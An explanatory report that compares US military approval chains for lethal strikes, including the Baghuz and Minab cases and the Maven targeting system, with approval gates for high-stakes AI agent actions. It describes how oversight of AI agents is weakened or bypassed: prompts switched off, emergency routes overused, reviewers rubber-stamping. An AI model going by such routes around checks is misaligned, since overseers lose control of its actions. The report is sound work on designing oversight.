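# What approval chains for lethal strikes teach about approving high-stakes AI actions

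## How a military strike is approved and how an AI action is approved

An approval gate is a point at which a proposed action stops until a named reviewer approves, changes or rejects it. Banks use gates for large transfers, and hospitals use them for dangerous drugs. Armed forces use them for lethal strikes, usually in an approval chain, which is a series of gates with a different person or body reviewing the strike at each one. Organisations that let AI systems move money, delete files or adjust machinery have recently begun to use gates for the riskier actions.

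Military approval chains have a long history, and their failures leave extensive records. After a mistaken strike, official investigators often reconstruct who saw what, at which minute, and why each person let the strike go ahead. Few organisations publish anything comparable about their AI systems. In this report, the proposer is the person, unit or AI system that puts an action forward for approval, and a reviewer is a person or system that checks a proposal and can block it.

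### The stages of a strike

What follows is the textbook order in the United States. In practice staffs overlap the stages and repeat some of them.

Target development starts long before anyone proposes to fire. Intelligence staff study an adversary and look for sites, equipment or people whose loss would serve the commander's aims. For each candidate, they assemble a file on where it is, what it does, and what evidence marks it as military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a 230-page manual on this process. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) reported that it includes a warning in bold type that careless work can in extreme cases harm the country's strategic position.

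The next step is target vetting, in which intelligence analysts check that the building is what the target file describes, that the coordinates fall on it, and that the evidence is recent enough to rely on. Vetting doesn't assess whether a strike would be lawful or useful, so a target can pass vetting even if attacking it is prohibited.

A military lawyer advises the commander on the law. The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives, and it forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* relays an outline of the process by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, in which the lawyer informs the commander of the consequences of various strikes. A lawyer who can only advise is not a reviewer in the sense above, because the commander can still go ahead.

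Staff also check the target against the no-strike list, a register of places, such as hospitals and schools, that US forces may not attack. In Joshi's outline, the intelligence directorate compiles this list alongside the database of possible targets, which can run to thousands of entries. The check is quick and mechanical, and it covers only places that somebody has added to the list.

The military then estimates the strike's harm to civilians. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with a munition. Analysts work out how far from the aim point the blast and fragments could injure people, and look for homes, shops or other civilian buildings within that distance. If they find any, they can consider a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, another angle of approach or another time of day. If civilians would still be at risk, the analysts estimate how many would be hurt, using assumptions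 about how many people occupy such buildings by day and by night. A higher estimate generally means that a more senior commander must decide whether to approve the strike.

That commander approves, changes or refuses the strike. Even after approval, the crew or the controller on the ground must still have positive identification before firing, meaning reasonable certainty that the object in front of them is a lawful target. They should also look for civilians who have entered the area since the approval. When a missile is aimed at fixed coordinates, there may be nobody to make these last checks, and the identification then depends entirely on the earlier work.

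The process above is for planned targets, which staff review over days or months. Military doctrine calls this deliberate targeting. Other targets appear during operations, such as a rocket launcher that drives out of a shed or gunmen who open fire on a patrol. In dynamic targeting, fewer people answer the same questions about these targets within minutes. They often have no file on the target and rely on live video, intercepted radio traffic and reports from nearby soldiers. Their information is current but may get very little checking, while information about a planned target can pass every check and then go out of date before the strike.

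### The stages of an AI action

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Suppose a company uses one to handle invoices. The agent reads an invoice and drafts an instruction to pay a sum into an account. The software around the model, which the company controls, compares the instruction with a list of actions that need approval. If the payment is above a set amount, it is on the list, so the software holds the instruction, saves the agent's place in the task, and notifies a reviewer.

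The reviewer sees a description of the proposed action, such as a payment, usually with the agent's reason for it. If the reviewer approves, the software makes the payment. If the reviewer edits the request, for instance by correcting the amount, the software carries out the edited version. If the reviewer rejects it, the software makes no payment and returns the refusal to the agent, which may then propose something else. The same steps apply to deleting a customer database or changing a pump's pressure setting, though a mistake there can be harder to undo than a wrong payment.

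A reviewer may not answer because they are asleep, the connection has dropped, or information they need is missing. An approval gate that fails closed blocks the action in all these cases. Releasing a payment after an hour without an answer in effect approves it with no reviewer.

Technology companies describe this arrangement as keeping a "human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites IBM's explanation that it helps to make an actual person accountable for what an AI system does. The organisation then knows whom to ask after a failure, but not how likely that person was to notice the problem beforehand.

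Set beside the military chain, the basic AI gate looks like this:

| Question | US strike | Basic AI gate |
|---|---|---|
| What is the proposal, and why? | Target development | The agent drafts an action and a reason |
| Are the facts right? | Target vetting by analysts | No separate step; the reviewer relies on the description |
| Do the rules allow it? | Legal review | Permission settings in the software |
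| Does it touch anything protected? | No-strike list | A list of accounts, files or machines that are off limits, if someone has made one |
| What harm could follow? | Estimate of civilian harm | The reviewer's own guess |
| Who decides? | Commander with authority | Whoever receives the request |
| Is it still right at the last moment? | Positive identification | The software acts without another look |

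Several specialists share these questions in a military strike, but the basic gate for an AI action leaves most of the questions to one person. That person has a short text and two or three buttons, and may not know that the job includes vetting or estimating harm.

### AI inside the military chain

AI is now part of the military sequence too. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply AI to drone footage, which piled up faster than analysts could watch it. Google dropped out of the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built around a shared map. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the Pentagon has decided to fund it permanently.

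*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how an operator uses the system. Maven takes in satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. The operator selects one, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The operator then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving the data between them by hand.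 Those transfers were slow, but each could also mean that another person looked at the target.

Targeting now takes fewer people. CSIS, citing an earlier assessment, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024 an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had more than two thousand. CSIS thinks Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. Defense One disagrees, and reads the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 as a sign that targets now move through the process faster than people can validate them. Neither gives the error rates from before and after Maven that would settle the question.

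The system gained language models, the technology behind chatbots, in late 2024. They let an analyst ask questions about the data in plain English, search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and request possible courses of action. The model was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with a designation that requires its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

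Accounts differ on how close the language model came to choosing targets. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category and rank them by strategic importance. Both accounts could be right if other components do the ranking. Which component ranked the targets makes little difference to the officer who has to approve a strike, because software has already determined the order either way.

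The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving the same way. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but has not published it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that a human operator initiates each action under the existing rules, while the new text envisages AI systems that start some steps themselves under a human supervisor. In June, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on software agents for this kind of work. The AI in such a system is a proposer, like the agent with the invoice. Officials insist that people still make the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to CNN.

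### What US policy requires of human judgment

The main US policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It classifies weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. An operator-supervised weapon can act alone while a person watches and can step in, which writers outside the Pentagon call having a human "on the loop".

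The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people believe it also requires a "human in the loop", but it does not. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons either, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. Certain autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to Hegseth about the policy, lists further safeguards: the weapons must work as intended, stay within geographic limits, and allow someone to end an attack.

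Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the vagueness deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting. This vagueness may be reasonable for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to drones, but it gives the designer of an approval gate very little guidance on what the reviewer must know or how long the reviewer should have.

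It is also unclear whether the directive covers systems like Maven. The directive concerns weapon systems, while Maven advises people who then use weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government should treat a software-run targeting process as a weapon system in its own right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House proposal would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process AI may be used.

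The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had warned in March that a January memo on AI "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. That is hard to reconcile with Gallego's letter, which still treated the 2023 directive as the core policy in June. Anyone relying on the directive now should first check whether the revised text has replaced it.

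### How reviewers go wrong

Human judgment helps only if the person actually exercises it. One common way people fail to do so is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what they already believe. For example, a man who suspects his neighbour of stealing parcels sees her carry a box indoors and takes it as proof, although she carries boxes indoors every week.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a dead-end sign. Critics of AI targeting worry about this most. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The advocacy group ARI goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), arguing that automation bias and short decision times systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Whether a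 word as strong as "systematically" is justified depends more on experiments with reviewers than on the structure of the approval chain.

An approval chain can also fail even when every reviewer is careful. In a shared-cause failure, one error gets past several checks because they depend on the same data, tool or assumption. For example, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander who all rely on the same outdated map can all miss the errors in it.

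The measure of a reviewer or a whole approval chain is its miss rate, the share of harmful proposals it approves. This rate is hard to observe directly because harmful proposals may be rare and some that get through never come to light. Auditors can instead run a seeded test, in which they plant a harmful proposal among ordinary ones, make sure nobody can carry it out, and see whether the reviewers catch it.

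## Deciding which actions need approval and from whom

Requiring approval for every action would use up the time that automation saves, so an organisation has to decide which actions need approval and from whom. It helps to consider how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect, and how much time there is to decide.

For the agent that handles invoices, the result might look like this:

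| Level | Example | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reading an invoice | Nobody; the software logs it |
| 1 | Paying a known supplier a small sum | Nobody beforehand; a clerk checks a sample each week |
| 2 | Paying an account for the first time | A finance officer |
| 3 | Changing every supplier's bank details | The head of finance and an officer from another team |

A known supplier can refund a mistaken payment, but money sent to a stranger's account may be gone within hours. Small payments also add up, so level 1 needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment.

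Time differs from the other three because a short deadline doesn't make an action less dangerous, so it is a poor reason to move the action down a level. Keeping a deputy on call or taking a smaller step first is a better response. For example, an agent that suspects fraud could hold a payment until the morning, and a person could easily reverse the hold.

### How the military ties harm to rank

The US military sorts strikes mainly by expected civilian harm. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, divides the estimate into five levels of increasing detail. An analyst who finds nothing civilian within the weapon's danger area can stop at the first level, and only the fifth level estimates the number of casualties.

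The rules for each operation could then set a cut-off for expected civilian casualties, above which the decision had to go to a higher authority. Under a U.S. Department of Defense (2015) instruction, an estimate above the cut-off made the target "sensitive", and according to the Joint Staff's slides, only the president or the defence secretary could approve sensitive targets. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) quoted a deliberately simplified version in which a lieutenant can order a strike with one expected casualty, but a strike with ten requires a major, 100 a colonel and 1,000 a general. The real numbers are secret and vary with the value of the target.

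Under the 2015 instruction, a target could be sensitive because of expected casualties, but also because the weapon's effects might cross a border. An environmental hazard could also require approval at a higher level, even when the casualty estimate was low. A company might likewise want a senior manager to approve any payment to a government official, however small.

Sorting actions by expected harm works only if the estimates are accurate. In Mosul in 2017, a US general approved a strike on two snipers without knowing that more than 100 civilians were in the building, according to Defense Daily. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. If an estimate leaves out the people inside a building, a strike can fall below the cut-off for higher approval when it should be above it. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting in Iraq in 2003, told Defense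 Daily that the military did not check its predicted deaths against the actual ones. An organisation that sorts AI actions by expected harm should compare predicted harm with actual harm, and require higher approval for an action when its mistakes turn out worse than predicted.

### Few levels or many

Each extra level of approval slows the decision. L'Orient Today's *Trump quietly rolls back restrictions on US airstrikes* cites reporting by The Intercept that some proposed strikes on suspected terrorists under President Obama needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president. Wes Bryant, a special operations veteran who later worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon, told The Spokesman-Review that strikes had been held up waiting for such approvals. He thought requiring them made sense for operations with major geopolitical consequences, but not for every operation.

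The Pentagon has repeatedly moved the authority to approve strikes down the chain of command. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the general running the war against the Islamic State could now approve riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's approval, partly because targets could disappear while staff waited for an answer. In 2025 the Trump administration let commanders carry out air strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. An official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

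Requiring approval from a higher level may also add little checking. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against the Islamic State, told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, to ask permission to exceed the cut-off. Austin told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". Perhaps Gersten only asked when he had a good case. But if Austin relied on Gersten's judgment each time, the call delayed the decision and attached a senior officer's name to it without adding a second opinion.

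The Pentagon removed the cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that a cut-off forces officers to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that civilians fared better under lower cut-offs, though the article gives no figures. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a cut-off of zero prolongs a war and gives the enemy more time to commit atrocities.

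A cut-off can also serve as permission to act below it. By Gersten's account, Central Command introduced the cut-offs after one of its lawyers stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in 2001. A commander whose estimate fell below the cut-off could then go ahead despite a lawyer's doubts. The same could happen with a spending limit for an AI agent if staff come to treat every payment below it as safe.

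Three or four levels of approval are probably enough for most AI gates. Another level is worth the delay if its approver has information, expertise or authority that the approver below lacks. If nobody at a level has refused a proposal for a year, the proposals may simply have been good, so the level's owner should test it with deliberately flawed proposals before removing it.

### The Baghuz strike

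In March 2019, the Islamic State held its last patch of ground beside the Syrian town of Baghuz. The US-backed Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) had surrounded thousands of fighters and their relatives there. Task Force 9, a secret US special operations unit, coordinated the air strikes.

Analysts, lawyers and a commander were normally supposed to review a strike in Syria. The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reports that before this review, drones with high-definition cameras watched a possible target, sometimes for days or weeks. Dave Philipps, one of the article's reporters, said in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that the whole process could also take minutes.

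The self-defence rule let the task force skip these reviews and call in aircraft directly, because soldiers in immediate danger can't wait for a legal review. It applied when enemies were attacking US troops or their local allies, but also when someone merely showed "hostile intent". According to The New York Times, a car driving miles from friendly forces could sometimes qualify.

Islamic State fighters counterattacked before dawn on 18 March. By mid-morning the coalition's drones had used up their missiles. At about 10 a.m. the SDF reported that they were in danger of being overrun and asked for an air strike. The task force had one drone over the area, which was unarmed and had only a standard-definition camera. An officer looked at its video, saw no civilians, and gave the order. Over 12 minutes, a US jet dropped one bomb on the site and, when people fled, two more.

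Staff at the US air operations centre in Qatar were watching high-definition video of the same ground from a second drone. It showed a crowd of women and children by a river bank. The task force worked in such secrecy that the staff did not know a strike was coming. After the strike, one analyst typed, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." An initial assessment put the dead at about 70.

Central Command first acknowledged the strike in November 2021, after The New York Times shared its findings. Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) reprints Central Command's defence with critical notes. The SDF had reported the area clear of civilians, and the nearest US special operations troops had reported seeing none. The strike cell did not know about the better drone. Central Command counted at least 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead, and said it could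 not determine the status of more than 60 other casualties because the video showed several armed women and at least one armed child. It considered the strikes legitimate self-defence, and proportional because no smaller weapons were available. Just Security objects that a lack of smaller weapons doesn't make a strike proportional under the law of war, because it doesn't show that the expected civilian harm was acceptable.

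The newspaper's account of the high-definition video differs sharply, describing two or three men with rifles who did not appear to be fighting. The sources also disagree about the bombs. The New York Times reported one 500-pound bomb and two 2,000-pound bombs, while Central Command corrected its statement to say there were three 500-pound bombs.

The defence secretary then asked General Michael Garrett to review the case. Garrett's team of 20 examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. The published summary, the U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022), concludes that the ground commander broke neither the rules of engagement nor the law of war. It found that he had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the strike areas, and "through no fault of his own" had relied on data that was not fully accurate. Garrett criticised late and incomplete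 reporting but found no evidence that anyone meant to conceal the strike. Human Rights Watch criticised the investigations for a lack of transparency, too little information from witnesses, and too loose a definition of combatants.

Even if Garrett was right on every point, the approval process failed. He judged whether the commander acted reasonably given what he knew. A designer also has to ask why the commander knew so little when colleagues in Qatar had a clear picture of the same ground. With allies under fire, there was no time for days of observation, but asking the operations centre whether anyone had a better camera on the site could have taken a minute.

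The emergency route became the usual one. By late 2018, according to The New York Times, the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of the air strikes it called in, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines. Philipps said that the small cell that picked the targets began to label most of its strikes self-defence because commanders on the normal route too often answered "no" or "wait". The 80 percent figure doesn't prove that any particular claim was false, as the task force could also count danger to its allies. Still, the reviews that were supposed to protect civilians applied to only about a fifth of the strikes.

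The pattern also appeared in Somalia. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) quotes a 2016 New York Times report that the US military had "routinely invoked" the self-defence exception there over the previous year.

### Rules for an emergency route

Some AI systems also need emergency permission to act without waiting for the usual approval. If an attacker is copying a company's customer records at three in the morning, a security agent may have to cut the connection before anyone wakes up. The permission should specify the danger that triggers it, the actions it covers, and when it expires. Many emergency actions in software, unlike a bombing, can be temporary, so the agent could be allowed to disconnect a server but not to erase it.

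Quick checks can stay in place even in an emergency. After Baghuz, the military began requiring high-definition video for similar strikes and made strike cells coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area. Just Security points out that such checks were therefore feasible even for self-defence strikes. For the security agent, the equivalent might be an automatic check that the server doesn't run anything that people's safety depends on.

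The route also needs its own log. An Air Force lawyer who reported the Baghuz strike raised concerns that the task force had added details to its strike log to justify the self-defence claim. Garrett's summary rejects the allegations of concealment. A log that the unit could not alter would have made the dispute much easier to settle. For an AI agent, the software should record who or what used the route, the danger claimed and the information available at the time, and keep later additions separate.

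Somebody outside the team should track what share of the actions that normally need approval go through the emergency route instead. The strike record doesn't establish a correct percentage, but a rising share should prompt an inquiry long before it reaches 80 percent. The inquiry should also examine why staff avoid the normal route. If nobody answers at night, the organisation needs more reviewers on duty. If staff avoid it because reviewers refuse requests, the normal route is working and staff are using the emergency route to bypass it.

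### What current rules and products require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, policing and essential services. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a company can comply without building an approval step.

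The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, and the system's logs must identify them. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception has to come from a law, so a police officer, unlike the task force at Baghuz, can't create it by declaring an emergency. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to count how often police act on a single person's check, even though a mistaken match can get someone detained.

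None of this applies yet. An amending law, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to set checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. This is close to sorting actions by severity and reversibility. An organisation that follows the advice still has to decide who may bypass a checkpoint in an emergency, and how much use of the bypass is too much.

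Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two leading AI agents that write and run software, let the user choose how often the agent must stop for approval. In early 2026, Claude Code by default needed approval before editing a file or running a command that could change something. Other settings let it edit files freely, restricted it to reading and planning, or turned off the approval prompts. In March, Anthropic added a setting in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Codex had separate settings for what the agent could access and when it needed approval. A common combination let it work freely inside the project's folder but required approval for changing files elsewhere or using the internet. A full-access setting removed both restrictions.

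These settings determine whether an action needs approval, but not who gives it. The request normally goes to the person using the agent, whether the action is renaming a file or deleting a customer database, and users approve nearly every request. A company that wants someone more senior to review the database deletion has to arrange that outside the agent, for instance by withholding the database password so that a named colleague must carry out the deletion.

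The weak point, compared with Baghuz, is the setting that turns off the prompts. The user doesn't have to claim an emergency, and the person who wants to save time also decides whether skipping the checks is justified. Administrators can block that setting on company machines. Both products can also send approval records to a company's monitoring system so the company can count the actions that ran without a person's approval, but it has to turn the records on and assign someone to read them.

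## Checking that the facts behind a proposal are current

An approval gate can send a proposal to the right person and still fail because a fact in the proposal is out of date. Reviewers usually see a short description, such as "naval building" or "verified supplier account", without the date it was last checked. On the first day of its war with Iran in 2026, the United States hit a building that had been a primary school for years but that US records still listed as part of a naval base.

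### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz, taught both boys and girls, though most news reports call it a girls' school. Its building was once part of the base next door, which the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) still used. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. The school got its own fence and three public entrances, the watchtowers were removed, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Reuters, whose reports Airwars (2026) reproduces, found a wall between the school and the base in satellite images from mid-2015, and murals on the outer walls by 2018. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils and was listed in a local business directory.

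28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Many parents were still on their way when at least two missiles hit the school. After the first missile, staff led a group of pupils to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that room. Accounts of when the school was hit differ by more than half an hour.

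Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile. Tomahawks fly to coordinates chosen before launch, so identifying the target depended on the target file.

The best-supported death tolls run from 156 to 168. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and gives 168 as its upper limit. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156, which includes 120 pupils and an unborn child. Iranian authorities gave a higher figure, telling The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (CNN) cites a state media count of 168 children and 14 adults, which may come from mistaking the old total of 168 for the number of children. Independent checking was difficult from the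 start. AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) reported that the agency's journalists could not reach the site.

### What US officials have said

US officials have confirmed very little in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike". He did not accept responsibility, and he called the school "an active IRGC base", which seems inconsistent with the satellite images. President Trump first blamed Iran, but later said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike.

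Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that a general from outside Central Command led the investigation and that lawmakers were demanding its findings in July. On 8 October, Airwars still listed the US position as "Under investigation" and recorded no US admission of civilian deaths. If the Pentagon has since released the report, its findings take precedence over the unofficial account below.

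### How the wrong label survived

The unofficial account comes mostly from reporters' anonymous sources. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the military's main target database and still classed the building as part of the base.

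An analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. A US official similarly told the Associated Press (2026) that one analyst had identified the building as a school but the people developing targets never learned of it. The Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press may have relied on some of the same sources.

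The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on staff to enter changes by hand. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, even though the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Staff reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the database. The imagery was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019, a year after the murals were visible to Reuters. If both reports are right, the images already showed a converted building, and the label was older than the images. Newer images alone might not have helped a reviewer who was only confirming that a building stood at the listed coordinates. Such a review can give a file a recent date even though nobody has learned anything new about the building.

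A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate a building years in advance, and that it may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike.

Target vetting, in which analysts check the underlying intelligence, should have caught the error, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting.

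The no-strike list offered little protection either. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when the Trump administration cut the office's staff. Just Security points out that a lawyer who started from DIA's label would also have found nothing wrong with the target.

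The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible, given the time and resources available, to verify that a target is military. Just Security argues that relying on years-old data is hard to reconcile with this duty when the target is a fixed building and ordinary satellite images show its civilian use.

The most serious allegation, which three sources made to CNN, is that senior officers received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared inside the platform staff use to develop targets. The proposed targets still went onto the strike list shortly before the attack. Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings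 for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. A Defense Department official said only that the investigation was continuing.

How useful the warning was depends on how many targets carried it. Commanders could have set aside a few such targets and attacked the rest, but if nearly all targets carried the same warning, it would not have helped them find the ones that most needed another look, such as buildings beside homes or schools.

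### Whether AI was to blame

CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times what was possible before the system. Many critics at first blamed AI, and those cited by Klare attributed targeting errors and unnecessary deaths to overreliance on it.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the opposite view for the news site Semafor less than three weeks after the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound had probably been on a target list the US compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing satellite images or doing a simple internet search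 could have revealed the school. That is a good argument for using software to check targets, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the software used that day. Either nobody used it for such a check, or it ran one and missed the school.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, also puts the main blame on people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) faults the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and its retreat from earlier work on civilian protection, but adds that AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in DIA's old label without checking it, the software may also have "laundered" the error by making an inherited classification look like a new analytical result.

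Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the military let targeting decline as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He also warned in Semafor that people may come to rely too heavily on a machine's output and cut short their own review.

The label was already wrong by 2016, before Project Maven began, so AI did not create the error. The United States had made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly relying on an outdated map. The two sides still disagree about whether fast software made people less likely to catch the old error.

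CNN's sources described a rush. The software may have caused it, because preparing a thousand strikes in a day creates a thousand files that somebody ought to check by the same deadline. Or leaders may have fixed the date of the attack, and commanders would have skipped the checks even with paper files. If a recheck takes one hour, fifty analysts working eight-hour days could recheck 1,000 targets in two and a half days. Real checks may take much longer, but a planned attack on fixed buildings leaves more time for them than a firefight does.

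Investigators could settle much of this with Maven's logs, which should record who or what put the building on the strike list. If the same coordinates appeared on a list from before Maven, the software did not select them. Investigators would also need to see the screen that each approver saw. If the database contained the age of the data and the warning but the screen did not show them, the software's design contributed to the deaths. If the screen showed both, the approvers were responsible for the decision to go ahead.

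Investigators could test the claim about speed by comparing how long reviewers spent on each target, and what share of old targets they rechecked, in campaigns before and after Maven arrived. A sharp fall in both would support the critics, although investigators would still have to separate the software's effect from that of the staff cuts. Until such records are public, the evidence points to an old human error that people had several chances to correct, but it doesn't establish how much the software reduced those chances.

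### What changed after the strike

After Baghuz, the military added specific checks, including high-definition video. The response to Minab is less clear. According to Cohen, about two dozen Democratic senators were still asking the Pentagon in July what it was doing to prevent a recurrence. A commentary published that month, *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), argued that the Pentagon was speeding up strikes without any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

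The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to connect the separate databases and use more AI. Software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon then announced a programme of AI agents. The Decoder describes it as a step in this direction but doesn't say what the agents would check. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, has also turned its attention to civilian protection.

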